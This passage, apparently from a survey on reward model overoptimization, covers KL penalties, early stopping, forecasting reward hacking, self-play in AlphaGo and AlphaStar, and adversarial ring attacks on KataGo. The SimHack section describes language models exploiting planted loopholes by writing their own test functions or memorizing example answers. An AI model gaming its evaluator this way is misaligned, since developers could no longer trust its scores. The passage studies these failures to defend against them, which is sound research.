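The alternative to retraining is to keep the evaluator frozen and limit how hard the policy optimizes against it. The usual tool is a KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it gave no benefit beyond that of stopping training earlier. They trained policies with penalties of different strengths. The penalty made a policy settle closer to its starting point, but at any given KL divergence from that point, the gold reward was the same as without the penalty. The proxy reward was higher, so the penalized policies looked better than they were. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

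Other work found that a KL penalty helps, which can be true even if the penalty leaves the curve unchanged. For an ordinary reward model, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* reports much better policies with a KL penalty than without. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that training with no penalty usually improved only modestly on the starting policy, while a KL penalty worked decently and a penalty on the size of the training gradients worked best. Both papers compare finished policies. If training without a penalty takes the policy past the peak and the KL penalty keeps it near the peak, the penalized policy will be better even when both lie on the same curve. Nathan Lambert's textbook chapter on over-optimization does conflict with Gao and colleagues' results. It states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization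 at a given KL distance, but it cites no experiment, and they measured the opposite.

A penalty also leaves the evaluator's errors in place. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge", since a policy confined to a small region still maximizes the wrong score within it. KL divergence is also a crude measure of how risky a policy change is. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move far in KL without affecting either the proxy or the true reward, and that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter its behavior while adding little KL.

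The more direct method is to stop when quality peaks, and the timing can matter a lot. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. The gold score, measured on a different and harder set of questions, peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600, the proxy score had risen to 72% while the gold score had fallen to about 28%. In the science version, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

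*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a steeper fall for a policy trained against an AI judge that reasons before scoring. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while the gold rating dropped from 803 to 502. An off-the-shelf judge, given no special training for the task, produced a much lower peak of 542, but at step 460 its policy was ahead. The better evaluator was worth having only for a developer who stopped in time. (The gold rating in that experiment is a reference score, and the researchers decline to read the drop as a decline in quality as people would judge it.)

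Stopping in time requires a measure of quality other than the proxy. *EvalStop* (2026) halts training when scores on held-out tests show overoptimization. In a simulated workload of training jobs, testing after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, but testing after every 30% saved less than 1% because the warning came too late. If people are the only reliable judges, each test needs fresh human comparisons of the current policy's answers, as retraining does. A test needs fewer of them, since about 400 are enough to estimate a win rate to within five percentage points, whereas reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments needed about 2,000 to beat chance.

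### Predicting when exploitation takes over

If developers could forecast the onset of exploitation, they could choose a safer training plan before paying for the run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tries to make this forecast for coding problems with planted loopholes. In one set of problems, the model could write its own test function and so pass any test. In the other, it could memorize the example answers shown in the prompt. The evaluator gave full reward for either trick, and its rules never changed. The paper defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers exploit the loophole.

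How often a model cheated before training did not reliably predict how soon cheating would take over, since some models that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that point. Sampling more answers per problem made cheating take over sooner, probably because it gives rare exploits more chances to appear and be rewarded. Starting with the easy problems had the same effect, perhaps because correct answers to the hard ones left for the end are too rare to compete with the exploit.

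SimHack simulates a training run by tracking, for each problem, the probabilities that the model answers correctly, cheats, or does something else. At each step it draws a batch of answers and updates the probabilities, including those for other problems, since rewarding a trick on one problem makes it more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fitted these influences to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used them to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training plans.

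Across eight plans, the simulator's median predicted onset of cheating was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same plan were off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much from run to run. One plan has zero error under both methods, most likely because cheating never reached half within the run, and without it the simulator's average error is 12.9%. Fitting the simulator took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 GPU-hours each.

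The team then used the simulator to pick four problem orderings, which delayed onset by 96.6% on average relative to four standard orderings. Before onset, the models also solved slightly more problems honestly. This is the most practical result yet for keeping an evaluator frozen, but it delays exploitation without closing the loophole. The method also needs a detector that can recognize the exploit and reference runs in which the exploit has already appeared, so the simulation would not include an exploit that nobody has seen. Onset is defined as the point when half of the answers are already cheating, so a developer who wants clean behavior would have to stop training well before it.

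### What stopping early gives up

Stopping training early also forgoes real improvement. According to Gleave's post, a model that only imitates people is much less prone to exploit an evaluator, but its performance is roughly capped at theirs. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty starts from the imitator and lets the developer choose how far the policy moves from it. A developer who trusts the evaluator less has to keep the policy closer to what it could already do.

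In the discussion under the post, one commenter argued that a reward model only needs to be accurate about the answers the current policy gives, and that each batch of human labels then allows a bit more optimization. On this view, an evaluator's weaknesses mainly increase the number of labels needed. Gleave partly agreed, but thought that number could grow exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one at a time. He also conceded that the KL penalty alone might be enough, which would make robust reward models unnecessary.

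His main worry was about a policy that has to do much better than people. If the starting model can't already perform at that level, it must learn to through a long stretch of reinforcement learning. Fresh human labels for all of that training would be prohibitively expensive, so developers would rely on the reward model, and the policy would exploit it. The commenter doubted that the starting model would lack the ability. Predicting human writing well probably requires a model to be smarter than the people it imitates, so light training may be enough to bring out superhuman ability it already has.

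The answer probably differs by task. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one. This fits the commenter's picture for general instruction-following, where the starting model can already do most of what is needed. Reasoning looks more like Gleave's case. The Wasserstein paper cites large training runs that improved mathematical reasoning with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. Those runs could optimize that far because their evaluator was hard to fool. With an ordinary learned reward model, a developer would have had to stop sooner and give up some of the gain.

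Gleave suggested a compromise that uses both defenses. Developers would train the policy against the current reward model, collect human feedback on the result, and retrain the reward model. They would then roll the policy back to its last checkpoint and repeat that part of training with the retrained reward model, moving on only when people approve of the result. The final policy would never have been rewarded for an exploit that people caught. He expected this to need many more labels than ordinary training, and proposed using the number of extra labels to measure how serious the robustness problem is. Other methods, such as averaging several reward models, are meant to make the frozen evaluator itself harder to exploit.

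Gao and colleagues offer a rough estimate of what retraining could win back. Suppose developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, and suppose α and β stay the same every time. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds add up to

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the final gold reward. In the illustrative example, using four rounds instead of one would raise the gold reward at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to about 3.24. This estimate is generous because it starts every round on the steep first part of the curve, where the formula is least reliable. Taken literally, the formula also implies that gains grow without limit as rounds are added. The estimate further assumes that each new reward model is as sound on the latest policy's answers as the first was on the original policy's, which is much of what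 must be shown to justify retraining. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not run the experiment.

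## How self-play corrects its value network

The case for retraining is strongest in board games, where a program can play against itself and the rules determine the winner, so every game provides a new label for the program's latest behavior. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero this way, starting from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

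### One turn of the loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs. For any position, it gives each move a probability and the position a value v between −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) and +1 (a certain win). The value output is the evaluator. Training repeats five steps.

1. *Search.* Before every move, the program simulates 1,600 lines of play. At each point in a line, it follows the move with the highest total of two numbers: the average value of the positions already found behind that move, and a bonus for moves that have a high probability and few visits. When the line reaches a new position, the network values it, and that value enters the averages of all the moves that led there.
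2. *Play.* For the first 30 moves, the program picks moves in proportion to their visits in the search, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move. The same network plays both sides.
3. *Score.* When both players pass, the program counts the board under the rules. It stores every position of the game with a result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
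4. *Train.* The training algorithm draws positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network to reduce the loss (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖². The first term pulls the value v toward the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities p toward the visit shares π from the search, and the third discourages large network weights θ.
5. *Replace.* After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over and generates the next batch of 25,000 games.

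The search sends most of its visits to moves with high values, so the program steers toward positions the value network overrates, much as a language model drifts toward answers that a reward model overrates. In self-play, however, those positions then enter the training data labeled with the game's result.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which counts a draw as 0 and skips the test match, so the newest network always generates the games. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source Go program trained with about a fiftieth of the computation of a comparable system. KataGo predicts a probability of winning, and its loss for that prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual winner.

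Both kinds of loss move the prediction toward the average result. If games from a position have an average result of m, the expected squared error of a prediction v is (v − m)² + 1 − m², which is smallest at v = m.

### A lost position rated as won

Suppose the network values a position at +0.9 for Black when it is actually lost, and the best alternative at +0.2, so Black's search chooses the lost position. White finds the refutation in nine games out of ten, so Black's results average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8.

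The average squared error is 3.25 with an estimate of +0.9 and would be 0.36 with an estimate of −0.8. If each round of training closes a fifth of the remaining gap, the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.56, 0.29 and then 0.07. That third value is below 0.2, so Black switches to the alternative. The games that exposed the error stay in the window for a while, so the estimate keeps falling toward −0.8 even though Black no longer plays into the position.

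The search can shorten this process. If the network misjudges a position but correctly rates the positions a few moves later, the simulated lines reach the loss and lower the move's average before Black plays it. Thomas Anthony, a researcher who was developing a very similar algorithm, made this argument in a 2017 online question session with AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver. Anthony reasoned that without lookahead, a network first learns to reach a position where its opponent plays badly, and later learns that the position was good only because of that bad play.

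### What the result guarantees

The argument for retraining depends partly on labeling exploits correctly, and self-play does this because the rules of the game determine the result. But correct labels don't ensure that exploits appear in the games (coverage) or that later training preserves the corrections (memory). Labels from the rules are also easy to produce, which helps corrections keep pace with new errors but doesn't ensure that new errors eventually stop appearing.

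Labels are guaranteed correct only for games that reach the end. To save computation, AlphaGo Zero resigns when its own search value drops below a threshold, and the evaluator's estimate then decides the label. Silver and colleagues limited the resulting errors by switching resignation off in 10% of games and setting the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in winnable games. That rate is an average over all kinds of positions, so a rare kind could have a much higher one. Wu dropped resignation from KataGo's self-play and finished lopsided games with less search instead, which he says gives cleaner and less biased targets. KataGo still uses some estimates as labels. In 2.5% of positions it tries an alternative move, and the value target for that side branch is the search's own estimate of the winning chances.

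A correct label can also be hard to learn from, because each game yields only one win or loss, which doesn't identify which of the many positions led to that result. Wu therefore also trained KataGo to predict the final score and the eventual owner of every point on the board. If Black lost because of a misread corner, the ownership error is concentrated in that corner. Without these extra targets, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

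### A position that comes up once in a million games

The correction in the example worked because Black kept reaching the misjudged position. Such a position could easily arise only once in a million games, because one network plays both sides. If the network rates it +0.9 for Black, it also rates it −0.9 for White, so White avoids it whenever another move looks better. The position then occurs only when White has no choice or plays an odd move. An outside opponent playing White who knew the position's true value would choose to go there.

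In a longer run, AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games over 40 days, so it would meet such a position about 29 times. The average of those 29 results would usually fall within about 0.2 of −0.8, which would be enough to expose the error if they arrived together. But the training window holds only 500,000 games, so at a typical moment there is roughly a 40% chance that it contains the position at all, usually just once. The network trained on 6.3 billion sampled positions over the run, so those few examples would have little effect unless training on similar positions also corrected the error.

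The search can also miss good moves that the network underrates. If the first evaluation of a good move is poor, the search drops the move before further visits can show that it is good. AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise into the move probabilities at the start of each search so that every move has some chance of being tried. Wu found in informal tests that this was not always enough, and made KataGo's search give each move it had tried a minimum number of further visits.

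KataGo also creates unusual positions on purpose. About 5% of its games branch off early with the best of a few randomly chosen moves, and another 5% start with extra stones for Black. KataGo plays these games to the end, so the positions get real results. Wu wanted it to handle positions that strong players would never reach, mainly so that amateurs could use it to analyze their own games, and he thought the effect on its strength was probably small. In chess, *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes related work that starts self-play from archived positions to get away from ordinary openings. All these methods broaden the range of positions in training, but someone has to choose which kinds to add.

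### When the opponent makes the same mistake

A frequently visited position can also keep a wrong value. If White finds the refutation in a fraction q of games, Black's average result is 1 − 2q. At q = 0.9 this gives the −0.8 of the example, but at q = 0.05 it gives +0.9, which is what the network predicted. Retraining then does not correct the value, although Black loses the position against good play.

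A low q is plausible because White uses the same network. If the network misjudges the position, it probably misjudges the positions after the refutation too, so White's search would not favor that move. White might even resign, which the program would record as a win for Black.

The labels in this case are all accurate, but they record who won between these two players, and the network's users want to know who would win against a strong opponent. Self-play corrects the value only if White sometimes finds the refutation by chance. Those games raise the value of the refuting moves, so the search visits them more often, q rises, and Black's average falls. If White never finds the refutation, more games only reinforce the wrong value.

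### Move 78

The value network failed publicly in the fourth game of AlphaGo's match against Lee in March 2016. AlphaGo had won the first three games and held a strong position for the first half of the fourth. Lee then played move 78, and AlphaGo answered with a mistake at move 79, according to the match log by Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports his explanation that the value network's output was around 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. On the scale from −1 to +1, 70% is +0.4. AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

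The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that Hassabis said AlphaGo had given Lee's move an extremely small probability. *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016) recounts that Redmond, a professional player, concluded the next day that the move did not work. If Redmond was right, AlphaGo could still have held its position at move 79, and the error lay in its reply and in the eight moves during which its estimate did not fall.

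According to Hurley's *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (2025), the AlphaGo team searched for a bug and found none. They already knew that AlphaGo misjudged a position for long stretches in about one game in five, and Silver had predicted a 4–1 result for that reason. The team called these misjudgments "delusions".

For this version of AlphaGo, the developers trained the value network on the results of fast games that the program played against itself, and repeated this several times, but the delusions remained. Gaps in the training data are a likely cause, because a move that the program almost never considers would seldom appear in its own games.

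After the match, the team built a benchmark of such blind spots and tried several remedies. Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, an interview with one of AlphaGo's engineers, credits a larger, redesigned network trained on more self-play. Silver similarly said in the question session that the team had been tempted to add human knowledge of Go but eventually eliminated the delusions by using less of it and relying more on reinforcement learning. He later generalized this in *Creator David Silver On AlphaZero's (Infinite?) Strength*, saying that a complex system can get rid of its errors only if it can correct them itself.

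The evidence for that principle is weaker than it sounds, because the team changed the network and the training together. When Silver and colleagues compared network designs on one fixed set of games, the new architecture alone added over 600 Elo points, and merging the move and value networks added about 600 more. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Some of the delusions may therefore have disappeared because a better network generalized better from the same results. Similar training also didn't protect the Go program KataGo from opponents that researchers later trained to beat it, as *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes.

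### Going in circles

Self-play trains the value network on a moving window of recent games. AlphaGo Zero adds games in batches of 25,000 and keeps the latest 500,000, so a game drops out after 20 batches. KataGo's window grew from 250,000 positions to about 22 million, but by the end that was only 9% of all the positions it had generated. Dropping old games makes sense because their results come from weaker players, who may lose positions that stronger players would win. But if the current players stop visiting a position, the games that included it eventually leave the training data.

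Forgetting can also lead to a cycle. Suppose strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that plays A trains against itself and discovers C, then moves to B, then back to A. Every new version beats the one before it and would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55% test, so the program's measured strength keeps rising even though it is repeating the same three strategies. The value network's ratings change with the cycle. It rates A highly when the latest opponent plays B and poorly when the opponent plays C, even though each of its labels is correct for the games it came from.

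Silver and colleagues saw no oscillation or forgetting in AlphaGo Zero, even though it never trained against past versions. Silver credited the search, which makes each version play much better than its raw network. Anthony agreed, and ruled out the slowly changing window of training data as the cause, because his program also learned stably when he rebuilt its data from scratch for every iteration. These results are evidence against a general collapse, but weaker evidence against errors in particular positions. AlphaGo Zero's learning curve came from games between its versions and related programs, and Silver acknowledged that self-play makes AlphaGo especially good at beating weaker versions of itself.

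### Past opponents and dedicated exploiters

The standard remedy for cycling is to keep old players and train against a mixture of them, which is called fictitious self-play. If the only opponent plays rock, a new player gains a full point per game by switching from rock to paper. Against a pool with equal shares of rock, paper and scissors, paper wins a third of the games, loses a third and draws the rest, so the switch gains nothing. To improve against the whole pool, a player must not forget how to beat its older members.

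DeepMind took this approach with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Players see only part of the map, and strategies tend to beat one another in cycles. A DeepMind post quoted by Inverse describes the danger as an agent "chasing its tail" and gives a mixture of all previous strategies as one solution.

Playing against past versions of itself can expose only those weaknesses in a player that an earlier version exploited. DeepMind (2019) therefore added exploiter agents. In what it called the League, the main agents train to beat everyone, while the exploiters train to expose flaws in the others, whether or not they would do well against anyone else.

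KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes the League, to which all agents regularly add frozen copies of themselves. Main agents play against all the past copies and against themselves, main exploiters play against the main agents, and league exploiters play against all the past copies. After adding a copy, an exploiter can reset to its initial policy, which was trained to imitate human players. That presumably pushes it to look for a new weakness instead of refining the last one. When an exploiter succeeds, its copy stays in the pool, and the main agents keep losing games to it until they learn a defense. This improves both coverage and memory. The resulting agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

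An exploiter can still miss weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave each exploiter a specific goal and reports that these exploiters were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's. Searching for flaws also takes a lot of computing power. AlphaStar's League trained three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, each with the same hardware for 44 days, so three quarters of the computing power went to agents meant to find mistakes.

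## Go weaknesses that retraining did not remove

KataGo's training labels come from the rules of Go, so a fooled judge cannot be the cause of a weakness that survives training. The cause must be which positions and moves the training games contain, or what the network learns from them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports a weakness of this kind, found in 2022, that let a very poor player beat KataGo almost every time. KataGo's developer and several research groups have been trying to remove it since.

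### An opponent trained against one fixed copy

The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. It learned much as KataGo had, from search and game results, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It trained only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves too would have taught it to imitate KataGo. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights.

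An untrained program loses every game to KataGo and learns little from the losses. The researchers therefore started the adversary against old, weak versions of KataGo. When it won often enough, they moved it to newer versions and then gave KataGo more search, measured in visits, roughly the number of lines of play it examines before each move.

The first adversary needed only 20 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor) to learn to beat KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, then passed as well and won on points under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained on. This worked in 99.9% of games. The team then gave KataGo a fixed rule against passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games. Repeating the attack on the patched program produced an exploit that no simple rule could block.

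### Capturing a ring

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it. The second adversary offers a small group for KataGo to surround, and KataGo's surrounding stones gradually link up into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and cannot defend itself. But for most of the game KataGo's value network gives it a better than 99% chance of winning, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post that explains how a person can carry out the same attack, describes KataGo playing small, slack moves elsewhere while its opponent fills the liberties.

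The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search. It still won 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a level at which the researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, although those two rates come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, one move can take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

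Most amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, so its wins over KataGo must come from a specific flaw in KataGo. Other programs share that flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, even though its search was still predicting KataGo's moves.

People can use the exploit too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other top programs.

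### Why self-play had not found it

KataGo played millions of games without discovering the problem. Its creator, David Wu, explains in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026) that this is mainly because rings are very rare in self-play, so the network judges them by patterns it learned from ordinary groups.

One such pattern involves eyes, the empty points a group encloses. A group with two real eyes cannot be captured. Players can usually tell whether an eye is real from the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two of them, the eye is normally false. This rule fails for some rings of stones, such as the two-headed dragon, which cannot be captured even though both its eyes look false. Wu says that this shape confuses people at first too, but that they usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

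Wu has also suggested that KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that works on branching groups but fails on loops. The count could go around a loop and include the same liberties twice, which would make the group look safer than it is.

Rarity may not fully explain the weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that self-play itself contributes, because a player that only meets an identical opponent has little reason to explore. Both copies of the network probably overrate the same rings of stones, so their games would reinforce the mistake.

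### Starting games from the known weakness

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions with a ring attack already under way. He later added positions that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. Starting mid-attack probably helps with the shared blind spot, because the capture is only a few moves away and either side can find it by search.

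Retraining worked against the original adversary. By May 2023, KataGo beat it in all 50 test games with only 32 visits. Without search, KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website. KataGo learned this defense from fewer than 1% of its training games.

The researchers then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings. Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on two later networks that had received more than twice as much of this repair training. The table gives the results, with their estimates of how much computing each adversary's training took relative to KataGo's.

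| KataGo network | Visits per move | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before repairs | 4,096 | Ring | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Ring | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | Ring | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | Ring | 75% | 9% |
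| May 2024 | 65,536 | Ring | 56% | 9% |

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. The adversary for the May 2024 network still won with a ring, though a larger and more oblong one. Its 9% share includes the compute used to train the earlier adversaries it was built from. The extra training against newer networks took only about 290 GPU-days, because Tseng and colleagues started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. The rising win rates at 4,096 visits give no sign that a year of added positions was making KataGo harder to exploit, but they don't prove that the repairs made it worse, since the adversaries had different starting points and training schedules.

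The third row shows the gift attack, which does not involve rings. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The superko rule forbids that capture because it would repeat an earlier position, and the delay brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves superko forbids.

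Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the version of the superko rule. In a comment under *Beyond the Board*, a post about the 2024 experiments, he says the network likely learned the wrong general lesson from ordinary games, where the shape occurs fairly often but the moves usually come in a different order and the gift is harmless. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so search fixes it much more easily than it fixes rings.

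Rings are harder to repair because there are so many kinds. Wu lists several ways they differ, including the size of the ring, the size and type of its eyes, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each group has, and whether there is another ring inside. He thinks any one adversary finds one or two flaws more or less by chance, and nothing pushes it to find more. Each repair then covers only the flaws that adversary found.

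The repaired networks learned something about rings themselves. In the 2022 paper, the researchers compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed or broke a ring. The activity differed mainly in a few channels of the 26th layer, and repair training changed the same channels in a similar way. That knowledge carried over to some new rings but not to enough of them.

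### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu kept the share of seeded games small to protect KataGo's ordinary strength. Tseng and colleagues cared more about robustness and tried a much larger share. They began with the June 2022 network and the original adversary, and repeated two training steps nine times. First, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results against that adversary stopped improving. Then the adversary trained against a frozen copy of the new KataGo until it won most games again or used up its computing budget.

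Playing the adversary directly avoids the problem of two players sharing a mistake, because the adversary captures the ring and the game's result reflects the error.

Each repaired KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on, at 256 visits. It also kept beating all the earlier adversaries, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to a training window large enough to include games from every round. But it remained vulnerable to new variations of the attack. The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its rings differed from earlier ones in their size, their place on the board and the small group inside them. These changes make little difference to a human player defending against the rings.

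In three of the nine rounds, the repaired network seemed to hold up because the adversary trained against it won few games. The ninth adversary also beat those three networks, even when they searched deeply. The earlier adversaries probably got stuck in training, so their failure was no evidence of how strong the defense was.

An outside attacker wouldn't have the developers' series of adversaries to build on, so Tseng and colleagues trained a new one from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to use rings. The new adversary discovered rings by itself. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' site, describes how the adversary first gets KataGo to form bamboo joints, pairs of stones that make strong, efficient connections in normal play but later become part of the ring. Trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final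 network, it won 81% of games against that network at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Another new adversary won 91% at 512 visits and also failed against deep search.

The training made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With both at 4,096 visits, the June 2022 network beat its repaired version in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be an unusually favorable test because playing well and playing robustly don't conflict in principle. But a developer would have had to accept a weaker program to get a partial defense.

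### A different kind of network

The programs that had lost to ring attacks probably all used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighboring points. Wu had proposed that such a network might learn a local way to judge whether a group is alive, which fails on large groups. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board in a single layer, so it might avoid this mistake.

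Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on self-play games for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, before any training against the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. This rules out convolution as the sole cause of the weakness, although they say a much deeper transformer might do better.

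A mixture of the two designs looks more promising. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated convolutional and transformer layers. What they call the attack probability was 23.91% for the mixed network and 70.44% for a purely convolutional network of the same depth. But they measured it on 24 games from the 2022 attack and did not train a new adversary against the mixed network. KataGo's first repair had also done very well against the original attack, then failed against a new one. Both networks learned from a million human games instead of self-play, so it is harder to predict how the design would behave in KataGo's own training.

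### Attacking a release that no longer changes

KataGo's value network, its evaluator, is retrained during development, but each published version is frozen. An attacker can download a version and train against it for as long as their budget allows, and the network is not updated in response. The 2022 paper assumes this situation and treats it as usual for deployed models. When Wu adds new positions to the training games, he protects later releases against known attacks, but the release under attack remains just as vulnerable.

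In the nine-round experiment, each side also trained against a frozen copy of the other, and whichever side trained last usually had the advantage. If the experiment had ended with the final repair, the network would have beaten all its past adversaries, and its developers might have called it robust.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program could instead keep updating while an adversary is learning to beat it, but they didn't test this. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defenses, so a defender who sees every attack could answer it with relatively little computing. But an attacker can practice in private on a downloaded copy and reveal the exploit only when it matters. An update made in the meantime might spoil the attack, as five months of repairs spoiled the original one, but only if the update happens to cover the kind of ring the attack uses.

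These attacks reveal only so much about ordinary training, because a dedicated attacker can find errors that a policy in normal training might never reach. The researchers rewarded the adversary for beating KataGo, so it looked for KataGo's mistakes directly. KataGo's self-play went years without running into the ring problem often enough to learn from it.

### What the repairs cost the attacker

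The best argument for retraining is that it made successful attacks take more compute, even though it didn't stop them. The original adversary won 97% of games at 4,096 visits after 2,223 GPU-days of training. Against the nine-round network, the only adversary that did well at that depth was the ninth in the series, which won 59% of games and had used 7,337 GPU-days in total, more than three times as much. The fresh adversary stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, with a 4% win rate. The 2022 paper had already suggested that much more repair training might make exploiting KataGo take too much compute to be practical.

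Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a program's robustness by the least computing an attacker needs, as a share of the computing used to train the program. For an attack that wins half its games, the share can't exceed 100%, because an attacker could train an equal copy of the program, which would win half the time. The nine-round network's share rose from 10% to 26%. These figures are upper limits, since a better attack might need less computing. KataGo's official networks show no such rise, as the adversary for the May 2024 network used only 9%.

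The extra protection also depends heavily on search, so anyone who runs the program with little search gets little benefit from the repairs. Against the nine-round network at 256 visits, the fresh adversary won more than 60% of games after 500 GPU-days of training, sooner than the original adversary learned to beat the unrepaired network.

Tseng and colleagues also set a standard that doesn't depend on the attacker's budget. A program is human-robust if it never makes a losing mistake that an ordinary competent person taking over at that moment would consistently avoid. None of the defended programs met this standard. Amateurs can defend against these attacks almost every time, by capturing the group inside the ring or by not giving away the two stones.

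### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In an interview published in March 2026, Wu calls the ring problem an unsolved research problem. He says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, because its training includes many more examples of them. But capturing races can involve several groups, shared liberties and eyes of different sizes, and he expects KataGo will still misjudge some combination with a large enough ring. The interview is edited from a podcast whose host dates the original research to a year or two earlier, so Wu may have been describing a somewhat older KataGo.

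KataGo is still training on computing time donated by volunteers, and its website had counted more than 106 million self-play games by November 2026. Its first official release with transformer networks came out in July 2026, and the project began moving self-play to them in late August. In September the developers reported that training problems were probably keeping the transformers below their full strength.

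The 2024 experiments give little reason to expect that transformers alone will solve the ring problem, but Tseng and colleagues' transformer was small and was trained briefly, without seeded games. The latest official KataGo network they used dates from May 2024, so none of their win rates apply directly to the new networks. KataGo's published ratings can't settle the matter either, because they come from games between KataGo networks, and a mistake that all of those networks share would hardly affect the results.

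## Retraining reward models on fresh human comparisons

KataGo gets an accurate label from the rules of Go at the end of every self-play game. For most language model tasks, developers have to pay people to compare answers, and the policy may have changed by the time the labels arrive. Teams at OpenAI and Anthropic tried several ways of handling this between 2019 and 2022. Researchers have since simulated the process to see which parts matter and looked for ways to retrain without buying new labels.

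### Collecting labels while the policy trains

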